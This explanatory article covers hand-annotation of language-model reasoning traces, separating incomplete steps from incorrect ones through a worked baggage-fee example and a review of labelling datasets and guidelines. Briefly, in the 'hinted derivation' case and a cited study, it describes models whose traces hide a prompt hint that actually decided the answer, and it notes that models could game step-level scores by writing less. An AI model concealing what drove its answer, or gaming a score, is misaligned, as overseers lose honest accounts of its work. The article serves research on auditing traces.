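# Checking the reasoning traces of language models by hand: incomplete steps and incorrect steps

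## What is a reasoning trace, and what can be wrong with one?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text in which a language model sets out steps towards an answer, before the answer or alongside it. Many people read these traces to judge whether to trust an answer, and some researchers employ annotators to go through them step by step and label faults. A trace may state something false, or it may leave out something that the answer depends on. An annotator who knows the facts can find a false statement by reading the trace, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission.

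Suppose an airline charges $40 for a first bag, $45 for a second and $100 extra for an overweight bag. A passenger with two bags, one of them overweight, owes $185. A model asked for the bill might write: "The first bag costs $40. The second costs $45. One bag is overweight, which adds $100. The total is $185."

### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token in a single pass through a network of fixed depth. This suits questions the model can answer by association, but not long calculations, where each step and the decision to stop depend on the result of the previous step. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass cannot carry out an open-ended series of such steps, but that a model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes becomes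 part of its input for the next one, so it can write down a partial result and continue from there. The paper cites a theoretical result about transformers, the usual architecture of language models. An idealised transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps.

Reasoning traces began in 2022 as a prompting technique, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Users found that models answered simple logic and maths problems better if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write traces unprompted. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

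This account explains why writing helps a model, but it does not show that the words describe what the model is doing. Quanta Magazine mentions a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

Outsiders cannot read the reasoning traces of the leading commercial models. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary on request. Google returns "thought summaries" of the raw text. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. Anthropic's newer models also hide the summary unless the developer asks for it.

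This limits what anyone can audit. If a summary of the baggage trace reads "added both bag fees and the overweight charge", nobody can tell from it whether the model charged $100 or $30. If the summary never mentions the overweight bag, the summarising model may have left out a line that was in the trace. Researchers who need the full text therefore tend to work with models such as DeepSeek R1, whose intermediate tokens they can read.

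### What counts as a step

A step is the smallest part of a trace that annotators label, usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *TRACES* (2026) lists the main ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers that the model produces, or by asking a model to divide it. Paragraphs seem to be the most common choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this choice by citing PRM800K, a large set of human labels on mathematical solutions, which treats each new line as a new step. It acknowledges that few researchers have tested any of these methods directly.

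*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared splitting 100 traces by paragraph and by sentence. Splitting by sentence raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, which made annotation more work. But 89.0% of sentences contained a single kind of mental process, such as deriving a result or organising information, compared with 73.2% of paragraphs.

The baggage trace has four steps if an annotator divides it by sentence and one if the annotator divides it by paragraph. If the model misstates the surcharge, annotators may report that a quarter of the steps are faulty or that all of them are, depending on the division. Error rates per step are comparable only between studies that divide traces the same way.

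### Why people read traces

Trust is the most common reason, but traces help with it only moderately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam but not enough to solve them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 60.9% of the right ones, compared with 76.0% for those who also saw DeepSeek R1's full traces.

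In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace judged answers more accurately overall than people who didn't (60.4% against 53.8%). The accuracy scores imply that they accepted wrong answers only slightly more often (about 55% against about 53%). These results are slightly more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, though with 25 people in each group, neither difference is very reliable. Still, readers who had the whole trace and a cash bonus for judging correctly accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

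Developers and researchers also read traces to find out where an answer went wrong. Nwadike and colleagues' main objection to scoring models on final answers alone is that such a score gives little help in debugging. A model that bills the passenger $85 and a model that bills her $115 both get zero, though one left out a rule and the other got a rule wrong.

Developers also use traces as training material. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how developers turn judgements about individual steps into scores. They use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, to steer a search through possible solutions, or to reward a model during reinforcement learning. Some of the programs that assign these scores were trained on human labels, so whatever the annotators overlooked may carry over into the models. If annotators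 penalise false statements but ignore omissions, a model can improve its score by writing less.

### Four questions about one trace

Someone who reads a trace may want to know any of four things:

- Is the answer right?
- Is each written step correct?
- Is anything needed left out?
- Is this how the model got its answer?

It is easy to confuse these questions about a trace, for instance by taking a right final answer as evidence that the steps are sound. Five traces for the baggage question show how the answers to them can differ.

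The full derivation is the four-sentence trace above. The bare total is one line, "The bags come to $185." The forgotten surcharge is "The first bag costs $40. The second costs $45. Together that is $85", and the model answers $85. In the misstated surcharge, the model writes that the overweight bag adds $30, and it answers $115. The hinted derivation matches the full derivation word for word, but the prompt included a note giving the answer as $185, and the model took its answer from that note.

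| Trace | Answer right? | Written steps correct? | Anything needed left out? | How the model got its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation ($185) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bare total ($185) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the fees and the sum | The trace gives no route |
| Forgotten surcharge ($85) | No | Yes | Yes, the overweight rule | Yes |
| Misstated surcharge ($115) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hinted derivation ($185) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

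The case is invented, so the last column is true by stipulation. An annotator who had only the text could not fill in that column, and would have to give the full derivation and the hinted one identical marks. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run an experiment on the model, such as adding or removing the hint and checking whether the answer changes.

Two of the other entries are open to argument. Whether the bare total is incomplete depends on the reader, since a passenger at the desk may need only the figure, while an auditor needs the fees behind it. Every line of the forgotten surcharge entry is true, but a strict annotator might count the unwritten step from "together that is $85" to "the passenger owes $85" as an error. Annotators need to agree on a test for such cases before they start.

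Real traces fail in the same ways. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had people label 2,598 responses from three models to questions that require combining several facts. The models received all the facts they needed. The annotators judged separately whether each step had support, whether the trace addressed the question asked, whether it established the answer given, and whether that answer was correct. In 145 responses, every step had support but the trace as a whole still failed.

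One of these concerned which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960, and that *Moonstruck*'s director was older. It then answered *Please Give*, an error that checking the steps one by one would not have found.

A model can also reach a correct answer through a flawed trace. The counts that Chu and colleagues report imply that at least 172 of the 2,114 correct answers came with an unsupported step. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces.

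Chu and colleagues attributed only 25 of their 145 cases to incomplete reasoning. In the other 120, either the trace pursued the wrong target or the model submitted a different answer from the one it had established. The count of incomplete traces is probably low partly because the questions were short and the prompt contained the evidence. Omissions are common in tasks with many requirements. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports completeness problems in 44.5% of programming tasks, more than any other kind of fault. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that in medicine, about 90% of leading models' steps agree with established knowledge, but the models' completeness scores are generally between 70% and 80%.

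### The usual criteria, and the one they lack

Researchers have given these properties confusing names, and "faithfulness" is the most confusing. Some use it for a trace that agrees with its sources, and others for a trace that reports the reasoning that produced the answer. Only the second sense corresponds to the last of the four questions. A trace is valid if all its written steps are correct and follow from what came before. The hinted derivation is valid but not faithful in the second sense.

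To bring order to the terms, Lee and Hockenmaier sort the existing criteria into four:

- Factuality concerns whether a step agrees with the question and any material supplied with it. (An earlier version of the survey used the word groundedness.) The $30 surcharge fails here.
- Validity concerns whether a step follows from earlier ones, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics it also covers correct calculation, so "$40 + $45 + $100 = $175" would fail.
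- Coherence concerns whether the earlier steps have supplied what a step uses. If a model went from "the two bags cost $85" straight to "add $100", with no word about an overweight bag, the addition would be incoherent. It would still be valid, because a reader could work out from the question where the $100 comes from.
- Utility concerns whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. A true remark about the airline's seat prices would not.

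The four criteria do not include completeness, and they apply only to steps that are written down. The trace with the missing surcharge meets all four: both fees match the airline's rules, the sum is right, each line has what it needs from the lines before, and each line belongs to a correct solution. Coherence comes closest to catching an omission, but only when a later step relies on the missing one, and here none does. The survey also defines utility as the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. That score might well drop once the trace arrives at $85, but it would not identify the missing rule.

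Some evaluators who work on particular tasks have therefore added a separate score for completeness. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* divides the number of requirements that the trace addresses by the number in the task, so a trace that covers four out of five scores 0.8. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores completeness from 1 to 5. A response gets a 1 if it omits several critical elements, such as a contraindication or a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss, and a 3 if it includes all the critical elements and omits only supporting steps. The response does not have to reproduce one particular chain of reasoning.

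Both methods depend on a list of what the task requires. The airline's fee rules provide one, and so does a programming specification. For everyday knowledge there is often no such list, and people then disagree about what a trace may leave unstated. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a sentence from a collection of science explanations, "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators marked as a necessary step in one dataset and an unnecessary step in another.

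## What makes a step incomplete rather than incorrect?

Incomplete steps can be hard to tell from incorrect ones, because an omission early in a trace often makes a later line false. It helps to ask what edits the trace would need to be sound.

### The repair test

The premises available at each step are the problem, the rules that govern it, and any earlier steps that are sound. An annotator can ask whether the step is true, whether it follows from these premises, and whether the trace shows that it follows.

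A step is incorrect if it is false or if it rests on an invalid inference, even when its conclusion is true. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, give the example of inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. If A, B, C and D are 10, 1, 2 and 1, the conclusion is true, since 8 > 0. If they are 5, 4, 3 and 0, the same inference gives 2 > 4, which is false. The inference is invalid in both cases, but a reader who checks only the conclusion will miss the error in the first.

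If a step is true and does follow, but the trace does not show how, the step is incomplete.

An annotator can tell the two faults apart by trying to repair the trace. If adding lines is enough, the trace was incomplete. If any existing line has to change, including the final answer, the trace contained an incorrect step.

This test applies to the written trace, so a trace can fail it even if its result is true. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran an error-finding system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision, but a mistake in the written argument is still an incorrect step.

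### Three forms of incompleteness

A justification gap is a claim that may well be true but appears in the trace without the argument it needs. For example, "The bags come to $185" gives a total without showing the addition. A reader can add the three charges above it and doesn't need to correct the line.

Huang and Yang use the term "justification gap" in a system that has language models check proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their prompt tells the checker to classify every problem it finds as either a "critical error", which breaks the logical chain, or a justification gap. When the checker finds a gap, it notes it, assumes the step's conclusion is true and reads on. When it finds an error, it skips the steps that rely on the error but still checks independent parts, such as another case of the same proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical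 Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) and *Discover and Prove* (2026) use the same two categories in their prompts.

A missing rule is a rule, premise or issue that the task requires but the trace never uses. Omitting it does not always affect the answer. Suppose the airline also lets members check a first bag free, and the passenger is not a member. A trace that ignores this offer still reaches $185, and someone can add "She is not a member, so she pays for the first bag" without changing any other line. An auditor would still want to know about the omission, because a model that ignores membership will overcharge a member by $40.

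An undisclosed influence is something that changed the model's answer but that the trace does not mention. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie created such influences by putting the correct answer into the prompt as a guess from the user. They then looked at questions that a model got wrong without the guess and right with it. They counted an explanation as complete only if it acknowledged the guess. If it did not, they judged separately whether its steps were valid, so an explanation could be correct but incomplete.

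The hinted derivation is such a case. Its arithmetic is correct and complete, but its account of how the model got the answer is incomplete. Adding "The note in the prompt gave the answer as $185" would complete the account, unless the derivation also contains a statement that the model worked out the figure unaided. That statement would be false and would need to be corrected.

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of omission matters. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short written account of a computation spread across a network has to leave things out.

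The repair test sorts the five baggage traces as follows:

| Trace | Lines to add | Lines to change | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation ($185) | None | None | Sound |
| Bare total ($185) | The three charges | None | Justification gap |
| Forgotten surcharge ($85) | The overweight charge | The answer | Missing rule, and an incorrect answer that results from it |
| Misstated surcharge ($115) | None | The $30 charge and the total | Incorrect step, and a total that inherits the error |
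| Hinted derivation ($185) | The source of the answer | None | Undisclosed influence |

### The forgotten surcharge

The $85 trace is the hard case. Every line before the answer is true. If the model had stopped before answering, someone could have added the overweight charge and a total of $185, and the trace would only have been incomplete. But the model answered $85, and that answer has to change once the overweight charge is added.

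When a missing rule leads to a wrong answer, the annotator needs to record both. Otherwise, either a developer cannot tell that the missing rule caused the error, or a reader of the annotations may think the answer is correct. The two entries also need a link so that nobody counts them as independent mistakes.

A trace may also lack a rule because the model reached its token limit. For example, a model might be cut off after writing "The first bag costs $40. The second costs". Adding lines would repair this trace too, but a reader can't tell whether the model would have applied the surcharge. Model interfaces commonly report when a response stopped at the limit, so researchers who keep that record can set such traces aside.

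Truncation can also make answers much less accurate. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each of four models used on mathematics problems without a limit, then allowed them between 10% and 70% of that number. With half its usual number of tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of answers right with truncated reasoning, compared with 53% when it had to answer without writing any reasoning. Grok 4.1 did much better, scoring 83% with a tenth of its usual number.

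Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished chains mislead the models. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that a model that uses its whole budget on reasoning never produces an answer. Either way, a study that mixes truncated traces with finished ones will overstate how often models forget rules.

### Skipped steps and invalid steps in PrOntoQA

Researchers have distinguished omissions from errors in several ways. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, defined the distinction precisely enough for a program to apply it. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, consists of short logic puzzles that a program generates from small hierarchies of concepts. A puzzle might state that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, then ask whether Fae is herbivorous.

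Solving these puzzles takes only one rule of deduction, modus ponens: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. The sentences are also simple enough for a program to translate each line of a trace into logic and check whether it follows from what came before. Saparov and He classify the steps by how they follow:

- An atomic step applies the rule exactly once.
- A non-atomic step applies it several times at once. Given that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are mammals, a trace might jump straight to "Fae is a mammal" and skip "Fae is a carnivore".
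- A broadly valid step needs some further rule of deduction, for instance to combine two general statements into "Cats are mammals".
- An invalid step does not follow at all, such as "Every carnivore is a cat".

They also mark a valid step as misleading if it leads away from the goal. For example, "Fae is a mammal" doesn't help determine whether Fae is herbivorous.

A non-atomic step has a small gap in its justification that adding the skipped line repairs, whereas no added line can repair an invalid step such as "Every carnivore is a cat". On puzzles that needed five deductions about invented concepts, 2.4% of the steps that OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote were non-atomic and 5.9% were invalid. The model skipped steps even though the worked examples in its prompt skipped none.

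Saparov and He accept a whole proof if an unbroken path of acceptable steps runs from the premises to the conclusion. A proof can therefore pass with an invalid step if the conclusion does not depend on that step. The repair test is stricter, because a false line must be removed even if nothing depends on it.

This scheme works well because the program has every premise and knows the only correct proof. Few real tasks offer that.

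### False and incomplete premises in law

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction for law in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*. They used 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, each with the relevant legal rules. They treated the last step of a trace as its conclusion and all earlier steps as premises.

If the premises are valid but do not fully support the reasoning, and the model picks the wrong option, the label is "wrong conclusion from incomplete premises", which would fit the $85 trace. If the model picks the right option on premises that do not justify it, as in the bare total, the label is "right conclusion from incomplete premises". Two other labels cover right and wrong conclusions from false premises.

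The premise labels do not cleanly separate omissions from errors. The category "misinterpretation" covers misunderstanding a rule and applying it wrongly, but also applying it incompletely and leaving out part of the context. Annotators label the premises first, then use those labels to choose a label for the conclusion. If they label an omission as a misinterpretation, they may therefore attribute a wrong conclusion to "false premises". This could be one reason they recorded far more wrong conclusions from false premises than from incomplete ones.

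Incomplete and incorrect steps can be hard to tell apart, as one of the questions shows. A person's legal domicile is the place where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely. Marla is in Denver for a two-year course and may stay there to work, but has no definite plans. Many models concluded that her domicile was still Montana, because the course lasts only two years. They may have failed to account for the chance that she stays, or misapplied "indefinitely", which in law can cover someone whose plans are open-ended. The conclusion has to change in either case, so the repair test marks it as incorrect. To find the cause, an annotator has to check whether the trace mentions Marla's plans.

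Mishra and colleagues also argue that when a model draws a wrong conclusion from correct premises, the premises must be incomplete because the model failed to write down something important. This seems too strong. In the earlier example about film directors, Qwen3-8B correctly established which director was older and then named the other one's film. No premise was missing, and the answer contradicted the trace. In their own table, they describe the premises in this kind of case as "sufficient", so it does not belong with the incomplete ones.

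### Errors that a step inherits

In the misstated surcharge trace, both the $30 charge and the $115 total have to change, but the model made only one mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes from their effects by linking each step to its premises, which it defines as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step. In the full derivation, all three charges are premises of the total. The $45 charge has no premises because it comes directly from the airline's rules.

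A step with its own fault, such as a miscalculation, contains a "native error". A valid step that relies on a faulty premise contains an "accumulation error". The $30 charge is a native error, and the $115 total is an accumulation error because it correctly adds $40, $45 and the wrong $30 charge.

Earlier projects mostly avoided the issue by ignoring everything after the first mistake. For example, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) marks only the first logical error in each trace, because later errors may depend on it. This avoids counting one mistake twice, but it misses any later mistake unrelated to the first. With premise links, an annotator can find both mistakes.

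Identifying the premises in mathematics problems seems fairly uncontroversial. Mukherjee and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview label the premises, and two of the authors checked 71 samples by hand. They disagreed with the model's labels in four, typically because it had listed extra steps.

The scheme does not handle omissions well, however. It defines premises as steps that the model wrote, so a missing rule cannot be a premise. The $85 answer has only two premises, the $40 and $45 fees, and both are correct, so it cannot be an accumulation error. An annotator would have to call it a native error or, judging only by the written fees, call it correct. To show where the $85 came from, the annotator has to add the missing surcharge to the chain as a separate entry.

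### How large a gap can a trace have?

The repair test works only if annotators agree on when a trace needs more lines, and they often don't. Huang and Yang write that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because a gap to one reader is a concise argument to another. Their checker sometimes flagged nearly trivial statements that no mathematician would call gaps. Lee and Hockenmaier similarly call judgements about whether a step has the support it needs "inherently subjective".

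Saparov and He dealt with this by scoring the same proofs under several standards. Their strict score counts only steps that apply the rule once, their "skip" score also counts skipped steps, and their most permissive score counts any valid step. Across 48 experiments, the strict score tracked the share of correct answers poorly and the most permissive score tracked it best, so they concluded that the strict standard may underestimate a model's ability to reason.

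That is a good argument if the aim is to measure ability. Someone checking that a trace documents every rule may still prefer the strict standard, since a model can be able to apply a rule and still leave it out. Nie and colleagues make the related point that a minor error may be acceptable in a sketch of a proof but cause a severe accident in production.

To decide how much detail a step needs, annotators can choose a particular reader. For the baggage traces, that reader might be a clerk who knows the airline's fees but has not seen the bags. The clerk could accept "The basic fees for two bags come to $85" without further explanation, but would need to be told that one bag is overweight.

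### Gaps that hide a false claim

An unexplained claim may also turn out to be false, in which case no added explanation can fix it. Nie and colleagues came across this when they rechecked Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which experts with PhD-level training had labelled every step. The experts had found no faulty step in 42 solutions. Nie and colleagues changed five of these from valid to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five left out an upper bound that takes a full page to prove in the official solution, and the other four contained a false step.

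One of the false steps could easily be mistaken for a gap. The problem concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The model's solution began with the claim that every cut inside the rectangle runs all the way across it, so that the pieces form parallel strips. The reason given was that if a cut stopped partway, three rectangles would have a corner at that point. This was left unproved, and a reader might assume that the proof was routine.

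But the assertion is false. A counterexample is a square cut into top and bottom halves, with the bottom half cut in two vertically. The vertical cut meets the top rectangle in the middle of its lower side, so only the two bottom rectangles have a corner there. No three rectangles share a corner, yet the pieces do not form parallel strips. The rest of the solution relied on the strips, so adding lines could not have fixed it.

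Huang and Yang's instructions for gaps would be risky here. A checker that treated the assertion as a gap would assume it was true, and if the later steps followed from it, would report one gap in an otherwise sound proof. Their system has some protection against this, because a model then tries to fill the gaps and the system rejects solutions in which major gaps persist. An annotator who only assigns labels doesn't do this later check.

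Annotators therefore have to try to write the missing lines or find a counterexample before they call something a gap. Sometimes they can do neither, and they can then record that the claim lacks support and that they do not know whether it is true. Calling it incorrect would go too far, since a better mathematician might be able to prove it.

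## How do people check a trace step by step?

An audit applies this kind of judgement to hundreds or thousands of traces. Its organisers have to decide which traces to include, what counts as a step, which labels annotators may use and what to do when annotators disagree. Each decision can change how many incomplete and incorrect steps the audit reports.

Four sets of human labels show the main approaches. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, from the same year, introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers simpler tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts find the earliest error, if any, in each of 3,400 mathematical solutions. In *Hard2Verify*,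 Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label the 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems that Nie and colleagues later rechecked. Labelling all 1,860 steps took over 500 hours.

### Choosing the traces

Human labels are expensive, so researchers rarely choose traces at random. To find mistakes that were hard to spot, Lightman and colleagues trained a model on the labels they had so far, used it to score new solutions, and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. In the main phase, only 13.2% of solutions ended in a correct answer. The BIG-Bench Mistake researchers picked 255 traces with wrong answers and 45 with right ones for each of the four tasks that people labelled.

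Annotators found a mistake in 266 of the 300 word-sorting traces, but the researchers had picked 255 of the 300 because the answer was wrong, so the results are not ordinary error rates. Choosing traces this way also favours faults that change the answer. The trace that gives only the total of $185 would be unlikely to enter such a sample because its answer is correct, even though it leaves out every fee.

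Pham, Le and Luu (2026) filtered traces differently in *GRACE*, favouring those on which three model judges disagreed. Their 437 test traces answer questions about supplied passages. The filter makes the test hard, but it may miss some omissions. If all three judges overlook a missing rule, they agree that the trace is fine, and it is less likely to reach a human annotator.

Pandit and colleagues collected solutions to 80 problems from three leading models, then removed degenerate responses and those with a few long, dense steps. This made labeling easier, but a reader might expect to find skipped reasoning in dense steps.

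### Splitting them into steps

Some researchers have the model mark its own steps. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to write one step per line, and Pandit and colleagues asked for a tag around each step. Zheng and colleagues had solutions from twelve models, some of which started new paragraphs far more often than others, so they removed all the line breaks and had another model add new ones. They then dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

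The long traces of reasoning models need finer divisions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats most sentences as single steps but splits a sentence if its parts do different jobs. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first half states a result and the second half states a plan. One author divided all 31 hand-labelled traces into steps, so that every annotator worked on the same ones.

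Long steps tend to lower the fault count, because two faults in one paragraph count as one faulty step. They can also hide some kinds of fault. Suppose one paragraph wrongly gives the overweight charge as $30 and then jumps to a total without listing the other fees. An annotator who can give only one label will probably choose "incorrect", so the missing fees are not recorded.

### Writing the guidelines

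Annotators for PRM800K labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it made progress towards the solution. A neutral step met the same conditions but made no progress. All other steps were negative. Lightman and colleagues also describe "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, which they could later count as positive or negative.

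Because a reader must be able to verify the computations easily, a true step that skips a long calculation may count as negative, just like a false step. Someone who later uses the labels cannot tell whether the annotator found a gap or an error.

ProcessBench has the same problem, though its guidelines mention omissions. They list mathematical, logical, conceptual and "completeness" errors. Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. But annotators did not have to record which type they found, because Zheng and colleagues thought it impractical to sort errors this way.

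Hard2Verify requires a step to be correct and to have enough support. Pandit and colleagues list unfounded leaps and missing cases among the reasons to mark a step incorrect. But solutions don't have to spell everything out. If a solution says that a second case follows by a similar argument, annotators have to check that it does, and if so, they pass the step.

Hard2Verify labels both errors and gaps "incorrect", as two of its examples show. In one, a model proved that an equality held for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. That inference is invalid, and no added line can fix it. In the other, a model divided its proof into cases and skipped one. If the result also holds in that case, adding the missing argument could repair the proof. The 780 steps labeled "incorrect" therefore include an unknown number of gaps.

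More categories do not necessarily help. Pham and colleagues use eight, including "rule violation", which covers both steps that ignore a stated rule and steps that break one. It was the largest category of deductive error, at 28.0%, among the model-flagged faults they used to develop the categories. That figure does not show how often models ignored a rule and how often they broke one.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, distinguished these faults more finely in a study of 50 traces on logic puzzles. They treated each sentence as a step and divided it into a premise and a conclusion. They labeled a step "insufficient evidence" if its premise was true but did not support its conclusion, and "cascading error" if it carried over a mistake from an earlier step. A premise that distorted one of the puzzle's clues had a separate label.

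Guidelines also have to specify which gaps are too small to report. Nie and colleagues' written policy is to flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it with standard methods. Routine algebra and well-known theorems can go without proof. The checking instructions in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) distinguish a "genuine gap", which needs a substantive new argument, from an "acceptable elision", which skips only obvious or routine work. A third category, "local repair", covers a wrong justification that someone could fix with a little work. The repair test would count this as an incorrect step, since an existing line has to change.

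In long traces, models also try out ideas and drop them. *TrajAudit* (2026) tells annotators of coding agents' traces to mark an error only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several hypotheses. Without such a rule, an audit may count many incorrect steps that did no harm. Lee and colleagues had a model judge long traces step by step and found that most of the incorrect steps were not used to derive the final answer.

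### Supplying a reference solution

Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one approach. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. This made labelling slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Pandit and colleagues also provided official solutions, but told annotators that other approaches could be equally valid. Their annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

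A reference is most helpful for finding omissions. Anyone who compares the $85 trace with the airline's fee list will see that the surcharge is missing. But annotators may mark a trace as incomplete just because its steps differ from the reference. They may also fill in a gap without noticing, because they already know the argument.

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, guarded against this by hiding the model's final answer. Annotators read the question and the rest of the trace, then chose the answer that the trace supported or marked it "inconclusive". They also judged whether the reasoning was coherent and contained enough information. This works well for the trace that gives only a total, since hiding the answer leaves nothing to read. It may work less well for the trace that omits the surcharge, because an annotator who follows the arithmetic will reach the model's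 $85 unless she remembers from the question that one bag is overweight.

### Piloting and training

A pilot can show that a labelling method does not work. In the first phase of PRM800K, annotators compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. After about 40,000 labels, Lightman and colleagues switched to showing annotators complete solutions.

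The researchers also began to test annotators. Each had to label 30 solutions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept testing annotators during the work and removed those whose quality fell too far. Such tests only check whether annotators notice the kinds of faults that the test solutions contain. If none of the solutions has a missing case, an annotator who never notices missing cases can still pass.

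Pandit and colleagues labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators and revised the guidelines. Ovalle and colleagues had two experts read about 100 traces before settling on their categories, which separate unsupported claims from contradictions. Auditors who need to distinguish gaps from errors could include traces like the $85 one in their pilot, to see whether annotators record the missing charge, the wrong answer or both.

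For *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, the annotators trained until they largely agreed, then corrected labels that a model had already filled in. Correcting a model's labels saves time, but it may make omissions harder to notice, because the labels cover only steps that are in the trace and don't prompt annotators to look for what is missing.

### Stopping at the first error

Annotators for BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench and the main phase of PRM800K used first-error labelling, stopping at the first faulty step. This saves time and spares them from judging steps that depend on an earlier mistake. Lightman and colleagues also wanted to compare step labels with labels on final answers, and labelling steps after the first error would have made that comparison less straightforward.

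Ignoring everything after the first fault is a particular problem if gaps count as errors. If a proof skips a calculation in line 2 and draws a false conclusion in line 10, the annotator stops at line 2 and the dataset omits the more serious error. Huang and Yang's checker avoids this because it continues after a gap.

Pandit and colleagues had annotators label every step, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect, even if its own logic was sound. Their guidelines give the example of a solution that states 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, even though 3 + 5 does equal 8.

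Steps that depend on an earlier mistake are also counted as incorrect, so there can be more incorrect steps than mistakes. The 780 incorrect steps come from 158 solutions, or about five per faulty solution. Some of these solutions may contain five separate mistakes, and others one mistake near the start followed by four steps that depend on it. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone.

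### Where is a missing rule?

First-error labelling requires a location, but a missing rule has none. In the example trace for BIG-Bench Mistake, for instance, a model has to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step correctly concludes that "credulity" comes before "phone" and "phone" before "ponderosa", but leaves out "hypochlorite", and the dataset marks this step as the mistake. The model's final answer then lists all four words in the right order. By the repair test, the trace is incomplete rather than incorrect, since adding the missing word would fix it.

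In their guidelines, Pandit and colleagues write that when a proof misses a whole case, "there is no concrete step to mark as incorrect", so annotators mark the last step. If the case is missing from an intermediate result, annotators mark the step that states the result and every later step that relies on it. Annotators may therefore mark one step or many for a single omission, depending on where it occurs.

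Without such an instruction, annotators may mark nothing. In BIG-Bench Mistake's arithmetic task, 255 traces had wrong answers, but annotators found a mistake in only 238 traces, so at least 17 traces with wrong answers had no step marked as faulty. The annotators may have overlooked errors, or the automatic comparison of answers may have rejected some right ones because of their format. Some of these traces may also have been missing something even though every line was true.

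An annotator using either first-error labelling or Hard2Verify's rules would probably record only that the last line of the $85 trace is incorrect. A developer who read that record might look for a mistake in the addition, even though the addition is correct.

### Second readings and disagreements

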